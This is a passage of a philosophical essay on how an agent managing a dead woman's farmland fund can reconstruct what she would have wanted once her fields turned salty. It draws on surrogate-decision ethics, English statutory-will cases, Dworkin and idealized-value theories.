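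One way to fill the gap is to pick a real moment in the patient's life. Stout (2022), in *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making*, considers which moment to pick. The surrogate could choose the last moment at which the patient was competent, but many people lose their abilities slowly, so she may have been barely able to decide by then. The surrogate could instead choose the time when the patient's mind was at its best, but that may have been decades ago, when other people and pressures influenced her, and it is hard to say why that time should count more than a later one.

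The surrogate could also ask what decision would be most typical of the patient, but Broström and colleagues describe a man who was mildly depressed for most of his life and whose typical response to a hard choice would be not to make one. The surrogate could instead combine the patient's recent, typical and clear-headed states, or imagine ideal conditions for deciding. Both approaches involve a person who never existed, and it is unclear how obeying that person protects the patient's self-determination.

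Marta was competent when she wrote her instruction, so the agent doesn't have to restore her ability to decide, but it still has to choose which version of her the question is about. Suppose that at 55 she ran the village's farming cooperative and took risks with it, while at 70 she was ill and anxious about money. At 55 she might have bought untested land in another district, but at 70 she might have kept the cash. Unlike most surrogates, the agent has an instruction given on a particular date. It took the money on the terms Marta set at 70, so it needs a good reason to prefer what she would have wanted at 55.

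Although the usual question is incomplete, different ways of completing it may still give the same answer. Marta, for example, would have refused to fund a casino whether she was 55 or 70, ill or well. An agent can try several versions of the question and needs to defend its choice of one only if the answers differ.

### A patient who must be awake to answer

A hypothetical question can also undermine itself. The philosopher Edward Wierenga found an example in 1983 in the case of Brother Joseph Fox, retold in *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals* (Nagasawa, 2008). Fox was an 83-year-old priest who fell into a coma during a routine hernia operation. He had told members of his community that he agreed with the Pope that doctors could withdraw a respirator from a patient who was "deeply unconscious" and "completely hopeless". The trial judge asked what Fox would choose if he became competent for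 a moment, and concluded that he would have the respirator removed.

Wierenga objected that if Fox were competent, he would be awake and not deeply unconscious, so by his own standard it would be wrong to withdraw the respirator.

The New Jersey Supreme Court had earlier worded the question more carefully in the case of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state. It imagined her "miraculously lucid for an interval", with no change in her prognosis. In the same position, Fox would be awake but would know he was about to lose consciousness again. Wierenga thought this still didn't settle what Fox would say, because someone who has just been through one miracle may hope for another and beg the doctors to wait, and Fox had never said anything about that situation.

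We can repair the rule by separating the situation in which Fox answers from the one he is answering about, so that he doesn't have to be awake and unconscious in the same situation. Philosophers do this with *possible worlds*, meaning complete ways things could have been. In the nearest possible world where Fox can answer, he considers the actual world, where he is unconscious, and says what should happen there. Nagasawa gives this version of the rule, and Deborah Barnbaum had published a similar one in 1999.

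Marta's agent needs this repair even more, because Marta would have to be alive to answer. A living Marta might need the money for her own care, dismiss the agent and run the farms herself, or keep the salted fields because she enjoyed walking there. Those preferences don't help an agent decide what to do with a dead woman's fund, but people often mistakenly appeal to them when they say "if she were alive today". The agent should imagine Marta choosing what to do with the fund, knowing that in the actual world she is dead and can't step in later.

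Nagasawa then shows that the repaired rule still fails for some patients. John Storar was 52, had a mental age of about eighteen months and was dying of bladder cancer. His mother wanted doctors to stop his blood transfusions, and the trial judge found that Storar would have wanted the same if he could decide. Nagasawa replies that we can't identify the nearest world in which Storar makes decisions. We don't know which facts would have to be different, or what sort of decisions he would make. There might be two equally near worlds, with Storar agreeing to stop the transfusions in one and refusing in the other. On the philosopher David Lewis's theory, a claim about what he would have decided has to hold in all the nearest worlds, so it would then be false that he would have agreed.

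Marta made decisions for most of her seventy years, so her agent has far more to work with. But two hypothetical worlds may still tie for nearest to ours. In one, a hydrologist warns her about the salt shortly before she dies. In the other, she wakes up today and reads the groundwater report. Neither is obviously nearer, so the agent can't use nearness to choose between them. It has to choose based on its purpose in asking the question.

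Johansson and Broström (2011) make a related criticism in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*. They accept that possible worlds may get around Wierenga's puzzle, but argue that the philosophers who proposed this solution paid too little attention to the moral point of substituted judgment. Broström had suggested in 2007 that the point may be to show respect, which includes trying to understand the patient's perspective and interpreting it charitably. Some ways of filling in the question would then be unacceptable because they are disrespectful, such as treating what Marta muttered in a fever as her considered view. Broström adds that if respect is the point, the question doesn't need to be specified in detail to make moral sense.

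That may be enough at a bedside, where the choice is often whether to treat, but not for Marta's fund, where the money could go to different places depending on which of several respectful versions of the question we ask.

### Using the agent's own judgment

Stout responds to the indeterminacy argument by proposing that surrogates ask a different question, "What would I decide if the patient's values were my own?" The surrogate uses the patient's values but weighs them herself, under the actual conditions of the decision. She no longer has to choose a moment in the patient's life and imagine how he would have reasoned then.

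Stout illustrates this with Phil, a retired philosopher who lived for his research and his family. Late in life he became so anxious that he avoided even minor decisions. After a stroke leaves him permanently unconscious, his daughter has to decide whether to remove his respirator. The younger Phil would probably have wanted it removed, but the older one might have found the decision too frightening to make. Stout's question lets the daughter leave out his anxiety and keep his values, and she has the respirator removed.

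This depends on separating what a person cares about from how they make decisions. Stout thinks other people can learn someone's values by watching them over the years, but can't see how they decide. He also thinks there is mostly no need to choose an arbitrary moment, because although a patient's most recent ability to decide is often worse than it used to be, there is usually no such reason to distrust their most recent values. If he is right, Marta's agent should use her values at 70, even if her judgment was better at 55.

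The proposal is weak here because Marta's attachments to farming and to the village now conflict, and she didn't rank them. Stout accepts that values can compete, and considers it an advantage that the surrogate can use her own judgment to decide between them. But two honest trustees could then read the same letters and reach opposite decisions based on their own rankings rather than Marta's. If the agent were an AI system, the ranking could change when someone replaced the model. Stout acknowledges the surrogate's role by calling such decisions "jointly autonomous" at best. An agent that uses his question should therefore tell a court or the family which parts of the answer came from Marta and which it supplied itself.

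### The lucid interval in English law

English judges had to be more exact than most philosophers because their documents disposed of real property. Lewison (2009) traces their reasoning in *In the Matter of P*. The Mental Health Act 1959 let a court provide for anyone a patient "might be expected to provide" for if he were not mentally disordered. In *Re L (WJG)*, Mr Justice Cross had to decide what else to assume about such a patient.

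Cross's hypothetical gave the patient the ability to decide but left his needs and prospects as they really were. Cross supposed that the patient "becomes a sane man for a sufficient time to review the situation" and knows that his illness will return. The real patient had no friends, lived at the state's expense and had no opportunity to spend his money. If Cross had imagined a permanent cure, the man might have wanted to keep everything for his new life. Cross himself called such assumptions "curious", as Harding (2015) notes in *The rise of statutory wills and the limits of best interests decision-making*.

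The fullest version came from Sir Robert Megarry in *In re D. (J.)* (1981). According to Harding, the patient, D, had left her house and its contents to the daughter who lived with her, and the rest to be shared among all five of her children. D then sold the house, so that gift failed and the daughter was left with the same share as her siblings. The court made a new will that in effect restored the arrangement D had chosen. D's problem was much like Marta's, since her circumstances had changed and the unchanged wording of her will no longer served its purpose.

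Lewison sets out the five assumptions Megarry used:

1. The patient has a brief lucid interval when the will is made.
2. During it she knows her whole past, and knows that her illness will return with its real prognosis.
3. She is the actual patient, with her own affections, dislikes and political or religious views, and not some average person.
4. Competent solicitors advise her.
5. She takes "a broad brush" to the claims of other people, and doesn't calculate exactly what she owes each of them.

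These assumptions fill in much of what Broström and colleagues found missing. They specify who is answering, what she knows, how well she can think and who helps her. The solicitors matter because D might not have realised that selling the house would cancel the gift. According to Harding, the imaginary patient can still ignore their advice.

But Megarry qualified his third assumption. The court should ignore likes and dislikes that are "beyond reason" and make the will that the actual patient would have made "acting reasonably". Real people often make unreasonable wills. In England, a competent person can leave everything to a donkey sanctuary out of spite. The family may be able to claim provision from the estate, but spite alone does not invalidate the will. Megarry's imaginary patient can't act on a feeling like that. A judge has to decide which feelings are beyond reason, so a test that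 was supposed to be about the patient depends partly on the judge's standards. When the Court of Appeal approved Megarry's principles in 2006, Lord Justice Mummery spoke of what the patient "would fairly do for herself", which also requires the judge to decide what is fair.

An agent may still have good reason to refuse a cruel or absurd wish. If Marta had hated one family in the village, her agent could rent to them anyway. But it should say that it is overruling her, because claiming that "she would have changed her mind if she were being reasonable" makes the agent's decision look like hers.

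Lewison's 2009 judgment ended this approach for English courts. He held that Megarry's assumptions no longer applied directly because the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires decisions to be in the person's best interests. Judges now had to take the facts as they were, so they could give up the "mental gymnastics" of imagining a lucid interval. They had to consider the person's present wishes as well as the earlier ones, encourage the person to take part, and consult the people around them. The same procedure applied to every decision, large or small, whoever made it. The court had to reach its own judgment, and Lewison doubted that it could properly make an unwise choice merely because the person would have done so.

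The law still involves hypothetical questions, because the Act requires the court to consider the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the person. Mr Justice Morgan explained in *G (TJ)* (2010) that a court following the Act will often be able to work out what the person would have decided, but is not obliged to. The case was about paying maintenance to Mrs G's adult daughter. Morgan approved the payments, even though Mrs G would never know about them, because he thought that a person's interests could include acting generously towards others.

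Most of Lewison's reasons are about living people. Marta has no present wishes and can't take part in the decision, and taking the facts as they are doesn't help, because she is dead. Her agent needs the mental gymnastics to find out what she would have chosen. Lewison had to consider what happens after death, since a will takes effect only then. He suggested that it is in many people's interests for their families to remember them with affection, as having done "the right thing". This could apply to Marta, but it also gives the agent another chance to replace her standards with other people's.

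Judge Hazel Marshall had proposed a narrower question the year before, in a passage Lewison quotes. A court thinking of overriding someone's wishes because of a fact they didn't know can ask whether knowing it would have changed their mind. Lewison worried that this could turn into substituted judgment. That is no objection for Marta's agent, and because the question adds only one fact, it is a good first question to ask about the salt.

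### A template for someone who has died

The same method works for a dead principal if the agent settles five things in writing.

**Which version of the person is answering?** The default should be the principal as they were when they gave the instruction, unless they were confused or under pressure that day. The agent should also note how settled the relevant values were. Moore and colleagues describe the ethicist Daniel Brudney's example of two Jehovah's Witnesses, one devout for many years and the other a recent convert who had belonged to several other faiths. Both would refuse a blood transfusion, but Brudney thinks that answer should carry less weight for the convert. If Marta had become interested in farming only a month before she signed, her agent should treat the answer with more caution.

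**Which facts does the agent add?** They include the salt, the price of land elsewhere, the cost of drainage and the number of families who still want to farm. The agent should also add that Marta is dead and can't correct a mistake later.

**Which faculties does it improve?** We could imagine Marta rested, unhurried and well advised, like Megarry's patient. Making her kinder or more open-minded is a different kind of change, because it alters what she cares about.

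**How much time passes for her?** An afternoon is enough to read a report. Thirty years could change her values.

**Does she answer as someone who stands to gain?** Cross's patient knew he would soon be unable to enjoy his money. Marta should likewise know she will never live on the land or receive rent from it. She may still care whether her grandson profits, because her concern for him is one of her own values and doesn't depend on her being alive to benefit.

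The agent can fill in this template for Marta in at least three ways.

| | Briefed for a day | Asked before her death, with foresight | Lived on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Marta at 70, when she signed | Marta at 70, when she signed | Marta at 100, whoever she has become |
| Facts added | The salt and the choices available now | A true forecast that salt will ruin the fields in thirty years | Whatever she would have learned by living there |
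| Faculties improved | Rested and well advised | Rested and well advised | None, and age may have weakened some |
| Time passed | One day | One day | Thirty years |
| Own gain | None | None from the fund, but she can still change her other plans | None, if she chooses for a fund that runs without her |

Suppose four families still want to farm and good land is for sale twenty miles away. A Marta who has been briefed for a day has the same options as her agent. Most of the neighbours she knew are dead, and strangers live in their houses. She might well buy the land so that the four families can keep farming.

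The Marta who gets the forecast has thirty good years ahead and can plan for them. She could buy fields on higher ground, save part of the rent for drainage, or order the agent to close the fund when the salt arrives and divide the money among the tenants. She might decide not to set up the fund. She may also be more reluctant to let farming leave the village, because she is thinking about neighbours she sees every day. Her agent can no longer follow some of this advice, because nobody saved the rent and somebody else may now own the higher ground.

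If Marta had lived on, she might have chosen the wetland, as her grandson says. She might also have quarrelled with him and refused to let his firm near the place. Any answer would depend on experiences she never had.

The briefing is the most useful of the three for an agent acting now, because in it Marta chooses among options that still exist, using values she really had. The forecast is a good check on it, because it describes a decision she had the authority to make while alive and could have written into the trust deed. If both versions of Marta would buy the new land, the agent has a fairly stable answer. If the forewarned Marta would instead have divided the money among the tenants, the agent should give the court both answers and the wording that produced each.

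### How general was the instruction?

In the first two columns, Marta keeps the values she had at 70, but the template doesn't specify how generally the agent should describe them.

On the narrowest reading, she wanted farmland, and the agent should buy fertile land wherever it can. On a broader reading, she wanted to support farming families, so the agent might follow the four families to another district or help them switch to a crop that tolerates salt. On a third reading, she wanted a living village, and farming was the means she knew. The agent could then pay for workshops, a school bus or a wetland that attracts visitors, even if nobody there farmed again.

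If the agent accepts the third reading, that Marta wanted a living village all along, the grandson can argue for the same wetland without claiming that her values would have changed. On a still more general reading, she wanted to do something worthwhile with her money, and almost any charity would qualify.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguishes concepts from conceptions. A *concept* is a general idea, such as fairness, that people share even though they disagree about what it requires. A *conception* is a particular view of what it requires. Dworkin imagines a father who tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. The father has certain examples in mind, but he expects the instruction to cover cases he never thought of, and he would accept that one of his examples might be wrong. He wants his children to be fair rather than to apply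 his opinions about fairness.

If Marta had written "keep the village alive", her agent would be in the position of those children. It could decide that the village now needs a school bus more than fields, even if Marta had always pictured fields. But she wrote about buying farmland and renting it to local families, which is closer to a conception because it already contains her view of how to help the village. The agent would need other evidence that she saw farming as only one way to do that.

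Dworkin returned to the problem in *Law's Empire* (1986). In one of his cases, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the law on endangered species stopped a nearly finished dam that threatened a small fish called the snail darter. Dworkin invents a judge, Hermes, who thinks that a statute means what the legislators who passed it intended. If they never considered a nearly finished dam, Hermes may be tempted to ask what they would have intended if they had. That question has the same gaps as Marta's. A legislator might give one answer while the bill still needed votes and another after the government had spent the money on the dam.

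Hermes eventually turns to the legislators' broader convictions, which can conflict. A legislator may want to protect rare species and also hate wasting public money. Hermes then has to work out which convictions best explain and justify the law as a whole. At that point he is interpreting the law and no longer reporting what anyone had in mind. Broström lists Dworkin among the few writers who had noticed a similar gap in substituted judgment.

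Marta's agent has only one mind to understand, so it doesn't have to combine the views of hundreds of legislators. It should be more reluctant than Dworkin's judges to choose the reading that makes the instruction look best. A law applies to everyone who lives under it, so there is a case for reading it in its most defensible form. But Marta was deciding what to do with her own money. If the agent chooses the most admirable reading of her sentence, it brings in its own standards, much as Megarry did with "beyond reason".

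A better method is to look for cases that satisfy one reading but not another. If a company from outside the village had bought up the fields and farmed them well, Marta would have got her farmland but lost the local families. If the families had moved away together and prospered on new farms, they would still be farming, but the village would be empty. If the village had filled with potters and software engineers, it would be lively but have no farms. Marta may have seen something similar happen in a neighbouring village, and what she said about it would help the agent choose a reading. If nothing she said or did distinguishes between the readings, the agent should keep them all and check whether they lead to different recommendations.

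The finished question might read: "Marta, as she was at 70 when she signed the deed, spends a day with a good adviser and learns about the salt, the land for sale and the four families who want to farm. She knows she will be dead when the money is spent and can't change the decision later. Would she drain the fields, buy the other land, make a wetland or close the fund?" The agent should write this down before it hears from anyone who stands to profit. If it later changes the wording, it should record why, so that a court can see whether the reason was new evidence about Marta or somebody's dislike of the answer.

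## Add the knowledge the person lacked

The finished question is what Marta would choose after a day with a good adviser, so her agent has to work out how that day would affect her choice. If she begins the day wanting farmland and ends it wanting a wetland, the agent needs to know whether she learned something or came to care about different things.

### Replace the beliefs and run the choice again

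The agent can correct for ignorance by replacing the person's false beliefs and running her decision again, as in Yudkowsky's bleach example. In his comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay, Yudkowsky says he wants instructions a machine could carry out, at least approximately. He compares this to writing a chess program. A philosophy student advises the programmer to make it play "good moves", meaning wise, well-informed ones that nobody will later regret. The programmer can't use that advice. If she has a definition of winning that a computer can check, she can start searching for moves that lead to a win, even if no computer is fast enough to search them all.

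The agent can ask what Marta would choose if she expected crops in the village fields to fail. That question specifies which belief to change, whereas asking what "a wise and well-informed Marta" would want is like the student's advice. Her instruction rests on several beliefs, including that the village land would go on bearing crops and that local families would want to farm it. It also expresses her attachments to farming, to those families and to the land around the village. The agent replaces the belief about crops, confirms that four families still want to farm, leaves her attachments unchanged and asks which available option serves those attachments best.

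This is harder when the principal was stubborn. Suppose Marta was certain that the village water could never turn salty because her family had drunk it for two hundred years. If the agent imagines an adviser telling her otherwise, it may also have to imagine her throwing him out. Whatever she chose after that would still be based on a mistake. A comment on *CEV*, an online post about whether people with opposed ideologies would ever agree, discusses a Christian fundamentalist who is told by an AI that God doesn't exist. The comment suggests imagining that he expects the same results from each action as the AI does, since it would be pointless to model him shouting back. So the agent should imagine Marta expecting seed in those fields to die, whether or not anyone could have convinced her.

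That works well for groundwater. It is much riskier for a belief that supports many of the person's values, such as a conviction that God gave the village its land. If the agent removed that conviction, it might also remove much of what made her care about the place. The decision about the salt doesn't depend on the conviction, so the agent should not change it.

The procedure also assumes that values can be separated from beliefs. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a robot called Clippy whose only goal, to make paperclips, is written in one place in its design, so engineers could make it far smarter and better informed without changing the goal. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such place, because their beliefs, values and habits of thought are mixed together. For example, Marta may have specified local families because she loved them, or because she believed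 outsiders would ruin the soil. Thirty years of careful farming by outsiders would be a reason to read "local" more loosely only if she was worried about the soil. Her sentence fits either explanation, so the agent should record how it divided values from beliefs and why.

### Means, consequences and changes of heart

New knowledge can affect a person's choice by showing that a means doesn't work, revealing a consequence she hadn't foreseen, or changing what she cares about.

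Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives examples of desires that change when people learn more. A thirsty man stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. A philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard becomes less keen when he hears that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. The thirsty man learns a fact about means, because drinking from that glass won't give him what he wants, while the philosopher learns a fact about consequences. The man still wants to quench his thirst, and the philosopher cares about money as much as before.

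For Marta, the salt is a fact about both means and consequences. Village farmland can no longer keep people farming, and a family that rents a salted field will lose its seed and perhaps its savings. The cost of drainage, the price of land twenty miles away and the effect on the village if the four families leave are also facts about means or consequences. Marta can take all of them into account without changing what she cares about.

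Her grandson might suggest a different sort of education, a month among wetland ecologists. She would learn some facts there, such as what a wetland costs to maintain or whether it would slow the salt, and the agent can put those in her briefing without the month. The rest of the month would be the company, the mornings watching birds and the long arguments about what land is for. If Marta would still buy farmland after reading all the facts, but would want the wetland after spending the month there, then the month changed what she valued.

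That change might be an improvement. Carlsmith illustrates how hard it is to tell with the example of a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He could call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards he would say he had learned a better way to live from it. It is unclear whether an ideally informed version of him should have read it.

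Carlsmith considers testing such cases by asking whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its message was. If a month among golf-course designers would have sent Marta home devoted to golf, then her enthusiasm for wetlands mainly shows that she enjoyed good company. But Carlsmith notices that the same test counts against ordinary attachments, since someone who grew up in a different town would probably have loved that town instead. Marta's love of her village, which is why her fund exists, fails the test for the same reason.

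The agent therefore can't use this test to separate good changes of heart from bad ones, but it doesn't have to judge them in general. It accepted money from Marta, who had particular values, and it needs a reason to replace them with others. She could have given it one by writing that she meant to visit the marshes along the coast before deciding about the lower fields. The visit would then have been part of her own deliberation, and the agent could include it.

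Arguments also need sorting by whether they serve the person's existing aims. An adviser who points out that renting the salted fields will drive the four families away is helping Marta pursue her own aim, but if he argues that birds matter as much as families do, he is trying to give her a new one.

### The fully informed adviser

The idea of consulting a better-informed self comes from philosophers who were trying to say what is good for a person. Sidgwick's version relied on accurate foresight. John Rawls suggested in 1971 that a person's good is the plan they would choose after careful reflection on the relevant facts and on what it would be like to carry out each plan. In his 1979 version of utilitarianism, Richard Brandt measured how well a person's life goes by the desires they would have if fully informed. John Harsanyi added in 1982 that the person must reason with the greatest possible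 care and be in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

Peter Railton's 1986 formula is the one critics usually attack. As Muehlhauser and Williamson quote it, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he contemplated his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and entirely free of cognitive error and "lapses of instrumental rationality". Such lapses are failures to take the means to his own ends.

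The double "want" makes the informed self an adviser, which handles cases like the film times and the soil survey. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) therefore calls these *Ideal Advisor* theories.

The formula has to change in Marta's case because her actual self can't follow advice, so the informed Marta has to advise the agent instead. She might know exactly which fields in the next district will turn salty in ten years, but she would also know that the agent doesn't, so she might advise renting land there for a few seasons before buying any. If she knew that her grandson could easily sway the agent, she might recommend a simpler plan than the best one.

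Taken literally, "fully and vividly informed" would also allow far too much information. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows that the same money could be expected to save several lives if he gave it to the Against Malaria Foundation. If he imagined those lives more vividly, or saw the effect of his gift, he would want to donate. A vivid enough briefing might likewise persuade Marta, or nearly anyone else who leaves money to a village, to give it all to malaria prevention. But Marta presumably knew at 70 that people elsewhere were poorer than her neighbours, and she chose her neighbours. A defender of Railton could reply that she didn't know it vividly enough. Even so, her agent accepted the money for a purpose, and should add the facts she lacked that bear on it.

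### Whether desires need correcting at all

In his 2005 article "Why Idealize?", David Enoch asked what justifies correcting people's desires, as these theories do. Some of the theories hold that things are good for a person *because* she desires them. Enoch illustrates the problem with a watch (a reader quotes the passage in the comments on *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer Gwern). We change a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to show a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and we would have no reason to maintain it. Similarly, if Marta's desires made things good for her, it's hard to see what a corrected desire would be more accurate about.

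Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that an informed desire would be more accurate about the thing desired. Someone who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they would make each other miserable, wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Sobel also describes a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, in which the organisers might clear the taster's palate between flavours and make sure she is equally hungry for each. They do this so that she knows what eating each flavour is like, and they don't need to know in advance which one she ought to prefer. Enoch rejected this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

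Marta's agent can correct her beliefs whoever is right, because it doesn't claim that her desires make anything good. It is trying to find out what values she actually held at 70, so it has the same reason to remove errors as someone who corrects a watch to tell the time. Enoch's comparison also limits what the agent may do. It can correct for the salt because that helps show what her values recommend, but the same reason doesn't allow it to make her fonder of birds, since that would change the values it is trying to discover.

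The comparison fails if Marta had no settled preference to find. She never had to choose between farming and the village, so she may never have cared more about one than the other. Carlsmith thinks this is normal for people, and that idealizing a person often creates the settled values it is supposed to reveal. In that case, the agent might get an answer only because of how it described the options.

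### Whether the informed person is still a good judge

Sobel, who later replied to Enoch, called the full-information approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). Muehlhauser and Williamson discuss four of his objections, some of which are much more serious than others when the principal is dead.

One objection is that a person has too many fully informed versions. Her outlook changes over the years, so each moment of her life has its own version, and these may give conflicting advice. Picking one seems arbitrary, combining them requires a rule for trade-offs, and showing that they all agree would take a substantial argument. Marta's agent has less trouble here, because it already has a reason to pick Marta as she was at 70, and because she can't form new outlooks after death. But even Marta at 70 could reach different conclusions depending on how she learned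 about the salt.

Sobel holds that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life may make it impossible to experience another without bias. He later gave the example of first kisses: someone who has had many can't experience another as they would have if they had never kissed anyone. An ideal adviser would therefore have to live one life, forget it, live the next, and get all the memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike having lived it, so the adviser could still misjudge. The process might also drive her insane. Requiring her to stay sane might not help, because anyone who could go through this calmly might be too unlike the original person to speak for that person.

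These two objections are much weaker in Marta's case, because she isn't choosing a life for herself. Railton's adviser may need to know how a life would feel because the actual person is going to live it, whereas Marta will never walk through the wetland or farm in the next district. She does need some idea of how the four families would live there, but she could learn that by asking them, as people usually do. The objections would matter more if a principal had left money to give others an experience she had never had, such as a religious vocation.

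Sobel's remaining objection is that the adviser might conclude her ordinary self would be better off dead. After experiencing perfection, she might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after an accident that caused severe mental damage. She would judge it by how far it fell short of hers, and might miss that it was worth living.

That advice can't harm Marta now, but the same bias could affect her fund. An informed Marta who had seen every prosperous district in the country might decide that her shrinking village wasn't worth saving. A commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay traces the problem to how people typically feel losses about two to two and a half times as strongly as equal gains. The commenter suggests removing that weighting from the adviser's values and giving her an accurate picture of how the original person would experience things. The agent can do something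 similar by finding out what the villagers think of their lives instead of relying on how the village looks to someone who has seen better.

Rosati doubts that the fully informed person would still be the right judge. Norlin (1995) reviews her two main arguments. Rosati starts from the idea that what is good for someone must connect with what that person cares about. If a woman freely points out her friends' faults, her fully informed self must empathize with the friends to understand how this feels to them. But if the woman has no empathy herself, she may not care what that self wants. Likewise, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate wants it.

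Rosati also questions whether such an adviser could exist. Tasting liquorice ice cream doesn't change anyone's taste for peach, but choosing between a life of attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity also means choosing which feelings to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to change so completely between them that she might have no personality left on which to base a preference. Murphy (1999) quotes a similar thought from Sobel, that the limitations these theories remove play a fundamental part in shaping our capacity to value things as we do.

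Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, tries to save the adviser's authority by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. Marta might have cared little about wildlife but wished she cared more. On Beaulieu's approach, this wish would give an adviser who loved birds some connection to her. The agent would need evidence of the wish, though, and can't assume that everyone has it.

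Norlin thinks Rosati doesn't quite prove that the adviser is impossible. He adds that her arguments affect only theories in which the person knows *everything* about her options, not a theory in which she knows everything she is capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free from emotional distress and aware of the available information. That is close to Marta's day with a good adviser, which gives her what a woman of 70 can take in without acquiring new sensibilities.

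Carlsmith shows where adding knowledge without limit could lead. He supposes that a fully informed version of himself would need a brain the size of a galaxy, and calls this version Galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He can't explain its appeal, except to say that it is a little like happiness. The original Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, and he can't tell whether Galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone wrong. If an agent's informed version of Marta recommends something that would have baffled her at 70, the agent has probably added too much knowledge.

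### A parliament of Martas

Muehlhauser and Williamson give two replies in defense of extrapolation. The first is that extrapolation only has to help find out what someone values, so it can be roughly right. Gwern points out that Sobel's argument assumes an adviser who must never err, and that it fails if some error is acceptable. A rough answer suits an agent that has to decide about fields and rents by next spring. But the reply doesn't show that Marta had a ranking of farming and village for the agent to estimate.

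The second is a model adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer simulates many versions of one person, starting from various times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they vote on choices and trade with one another. The parliament gives the many voices a way to reach a decision, and it avoids amnesia because each member lives only one life.

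Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge that the model leaves several problems unsolved. No member has lived every life, so all of them may misjudge some part of the lives they compare. A member might still despise ordinary lives and give biased advice. If most possible paths would drive the person insane, picking members at random could produce what Muehlhauser and Williamson call "a vote by the mad". Simulations detailed enough to be accurate might also deserve moral consideration.

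Nobody can run this parliament for Marta, but an agent could sketch a rough version on paper. One member would have heard about the salt from a hydrologist, another would have heard about it from the tenants, and a third would remember running the cooperative at 55. The agent would have to choose the members, and that choice would largely decide the vote. It would also have to compare how strongly the members feel. Muehlhauser and Williamson liken this to comparing the well-being of different people, because it's unclear how a number Marta gives an option at one time relates to a number she gives it at another.

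Trading could also produce a deal that every member accepts but that the real Marta might have thought worse than spending the whole fund in one place. A member who cares most about farming and one who cares most about the village might agree to spend half the fund in the next district and half on a few drained fields at home, leaving too little land in either place to support a family.

Muehlhauser and Williamson say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew their parliaments' decisions. They could think a decision over and reject it if it seemed wrong. When the principal is dead, the agent gets the parliament's decision, but nobody can tell the agent if the members were badly chosen.

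### The order in which she learns things

Even carefully selected facts have to reach Marta in some order, and for a real person that order can matter a great deal. If she were a perfect reasoner with settled values, it wouldn't matter, because she would reach the same beliefs and make the same choice whatever the order.

Suppose the adviser starts with the good land twenty miles away. By lunchtime, Marta plans to farm there, and when she learns in the afternoon that the village would empty, she treats this as a drawback of moving. If he starts with the empty village, she may spend the morning looking for ways to keep people there, and moving to the distant land will then seem like giving up. Either way, she has the same facts by evening, but she has weighed the later ones against a plan she had already begun to accept.

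Experiences make this worse, because the first can change the person before she has the second. After a month with the ecologists, Marta might see the four families as people who are draining a marsh. If she had stayed with the families first, she might have seen the ecologists as people who wanted the families' fields.

The organisers of Sobel's ice-cream test can partly fix it by varying the order of the flavours, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one, and by letting the taster's palate recover in between. This works because tasting one flavour usually doesn't change her preferences. It wouldn't work for first kisses, or for a month that changed what Marta cared about.

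The post *CEV* raises a similar problem about the order of the agent's steps. It proposes that an AI serving all of humanity should combine people's existing wishes before extrapolating them, because wishes may be harder to reconcile after extrapolation. Marta's agent could likewise settle how she ranked farming against the village before it adds the knowledge of the salt. But while the fields were good, she might have said offhand that farming mattered most because she had nothing to lose by saying so. If the agent adds the knowledge first, she has to rank them when she can keep only one. That is the choice the agent faces, but all the evidence about her comes from before the salt.

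A living principal could help settle which order of briefing was fair. She could complain that the adviser didn't mention the village until the last five minutes, ask to hear that part again, or sleep on it and bring a neighbour the next day. Her complaint wouldn't be neutral, because the briefing would already have influenced her, but she would be entitled to make it and the agent could act on it. Carlsmith relies on this kind of authority in the end. He thinks our hypothetical selves can't tell us what to value unless we choose to let them, and that each of us has to make that choice here and now.

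Marta can't make that choice, and asking an imagined Marta which order was fair doesn't help, because she might favor whichever order she was given, whether she met the ecologists or the families first. The agent can still try the facts in both orders. If she would buy the new land either way, it needn't decide which order was fair. If her answer changes, the agent doesn't know enough about her values to settle the matter, and a longer briefing may only give it more orders to choose from.

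## Decide whether to add decades of value change

A day with a good adviser gives Marta new facts but leaves her attachments as they were at 70. Her grandson wants the agent to go further and imagine how thirty more years in the village would have changed those attachments. His argument works only if somebody can predict what she would have come to care about, and if that prediction is a reason to spend her money differently.

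Predicting how Marta's values would have changed is a separate problem from deciding whether those changes should count. Even a perfect forecast of her values at 100 might give the agent no reason to act on them, because she never came to hold them. Her later values might also deserve a great deal of respect even though nobody knows what they would have been. People who say "she'd have come round by now" are predicting a change and assuming that it matters. The agent should ask them how they know she would have changed, and then why that should count.

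### Lasting change and passing change

Sociologists study how much adults change to understand how whole societies change. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models of a person who answers the same survey question several times.

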